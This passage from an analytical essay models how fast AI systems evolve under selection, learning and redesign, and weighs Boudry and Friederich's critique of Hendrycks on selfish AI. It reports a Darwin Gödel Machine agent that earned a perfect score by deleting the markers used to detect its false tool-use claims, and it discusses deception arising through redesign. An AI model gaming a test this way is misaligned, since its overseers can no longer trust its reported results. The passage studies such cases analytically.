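| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the better lineage is very rare at first. With a growth advantage of 0.081 per generation, it takes about 114 generations to reach half the population. The other two mechanisms don't have this delay.

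Learning can also slow adaptation, because selection weakens as the worse lineage improves and becomes harder for the better one to replace. If learning closes only a hundredth of the gap per generation, the population needs 223 generations to reach the 1 per cent level, compared with 145 for selection alone.

The benefit of more variants depends on how far one variant can go. Lo and Zhao measure it as the average amount by which search reduces the logarithm of the gap in each generation. If a variant can close the whole gap, the gain from n variants is

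1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is 1 for one variant, 2.9 for ten and 5.2 for a hundred. If a variant can close at most half the gap, as in the table, the gain can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, and a single variant already provides 0.31. This is why going from ten variants to twenty saves only about 0.2 of a generation at the 1 per cent level.

These results assume that every variant moves in the right direction. Suppose each generation produces one variant, but only one in 14 is useful, roughly the acceptance rate in AIDE², and the evaluator discards the rest. The model's long-run rates then imply that reaching the 1 per cent level takes about 18 generations instead of 6.2, which makes the process not much faster than learning alone.

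### Fast progress towards the wrong target

The evaluator may also be wrong about what counts as an improvement. In Lo and Zhao's version of this problem, search and learning move the worse lineage towards the evaluator's target, but the number of offspring still depends on the true odds. The lineage approaches the wrong target just as fast as it would have approached the right one, and generating more variants gets it there sooner.

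For example, suppose the true optimum is still 60 per cent but the evaluator's target is 50. With one variant per generation, the lineage's score improves rapidly and has almost no room left to improve after about six generations. But about a quarter of the original shortfall in growth remains, and further search cannot remove it.

Selection can still correct the population, because the rare lineage that chooses the first action 60 per cent of the time grows faster. But its advantage is only 0.02 per generation, so it needs about 450 generations to reach half the population. If each generation lasted a day, the lineage would approach the wrong target within a week, and selection would take about 15 months to undo the mistake. If the rare lineage were absent at the start, selection could not undo the mistake, because the model has no mutation.

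Lo and Zhao mention a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which an agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. It earned a perfect score by deleting the markers the test used to detect these claims. Counting generations would correctly measure how fast the score rose, but the agent had not solved the problem.

### Selection with foresight

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) argues that intelligent direction makes AI evolution less Darwinian. It builds on Godfrey-Smith's view that evolutionary processes can be Darwinian to different degrees. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit traits from only a few parents, traits change in small steps, and nobody plans the result. AI companies, by contrast, borrow ideas from one another, make large design changes and choose which systems to develop further.

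Boudry and Friederich consider the last of these the most important. They dispute Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, they say, but breeders have made many dogs obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. They think their objection would still apply if AI systems took over designing their successors, because those systems would also plan ahead.

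Hendrycks could reply that selection operates regardless of what produces the variation. Boudry and Friederich accept that directed changes can meet Lewontin's three conditions, which Hendrycks relies on. Hendrycks also doubts that developers choose freely, because a company that puts safety ahead of performance may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

This reply shows that selection can be present, but a forecast also depends on how much of the change selection causes. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, which require individuals to pass on their variation "without developmental bias". Engineers who deliberately change the same trait in every successor introduce such a bias, as do the people on Hugging Face who turn multilingual models into mostly English ones.

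The Price equation separates the effect of selection from that of redesign. Suppose versions A and B of an assistant score 50 and 60 on a test and each runs on half of a company's computers, so the average is 55. Customers then switch to B until it runs on 70 per cent of the computers, which raises the average to 57. Engineers then replace each version with a successor that scores 15 points higher, which raises the average to 72. Selection contributed 2 of the 17 points gained, and redesign 15.

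More frequent generations would affect the two parts differently. If the company moved from one release a year to two, and each release multiplied B's odds by the same amount, selection would add about 3.4 points a year instead of 2. The engineers would still add 15 points a year unless they also worked faster. Multiplying all 17 points by the number of generations would give a forecast of 34.

Boudry and Friederich have the stronger case for forecasting speed when engineers do most of the redesigning, but their case is weaker as reassurance about the result. Lo and Zhao's wrong-target example involves the same purposeful evaluation that breeders provide, and it fails faster when the search is better. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Breeders who knew nothing of genes sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, and a military could breed AI systems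 to kill.

They also point out that deception would count as a Darwinian outcome only if it built up over many generations without developers stopping it. But a redesign could introduce deception in one generation. A low generation count would therefore not be evidence against deception arising this way, whether or not we call it natural selection.

### Reporting a few large steps

When a few redesigns cause most of the change, the average change per generation is a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose an assistant's test score rises by 30 points over ten generations, with a rise of 1 point in nine of them and 21 points in the other. The average is 3 points per generation, but no generation's rise was close to 3 points.

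| Forecast for the next five generations | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten generations | 15 points |
| Small changes only | 5 points |
| One more redesign of the same size | 25 points |

The modeller should report the typical step (1 point), the largest step (21 points) and the largest step's share of the total (70 per cent). Also giving the steps in standard deviations would show which ones went far beyond the existing variation. If the data allow it, the modeller should also report how much of the change came from selection and how much from redesign.

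Small changes may reasonably follow the generation clock. Redesigns depend more on research, money and computing power, so doubling the number of weekly fine-tuning runs would not by itself double the number of newly pretrained models. The modeller should therefore give the dates of redesigns and estimate how many occur per year.

Estimates of how often redesigns occur will often be very uncertain. If redesigns occur independently at a steady average rate, observing one in ten generations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.6 redesigns per ten generations. Publishing separate forecasts for no redesign, one redesign and several is more honest than combining them into a single speed of evolution.
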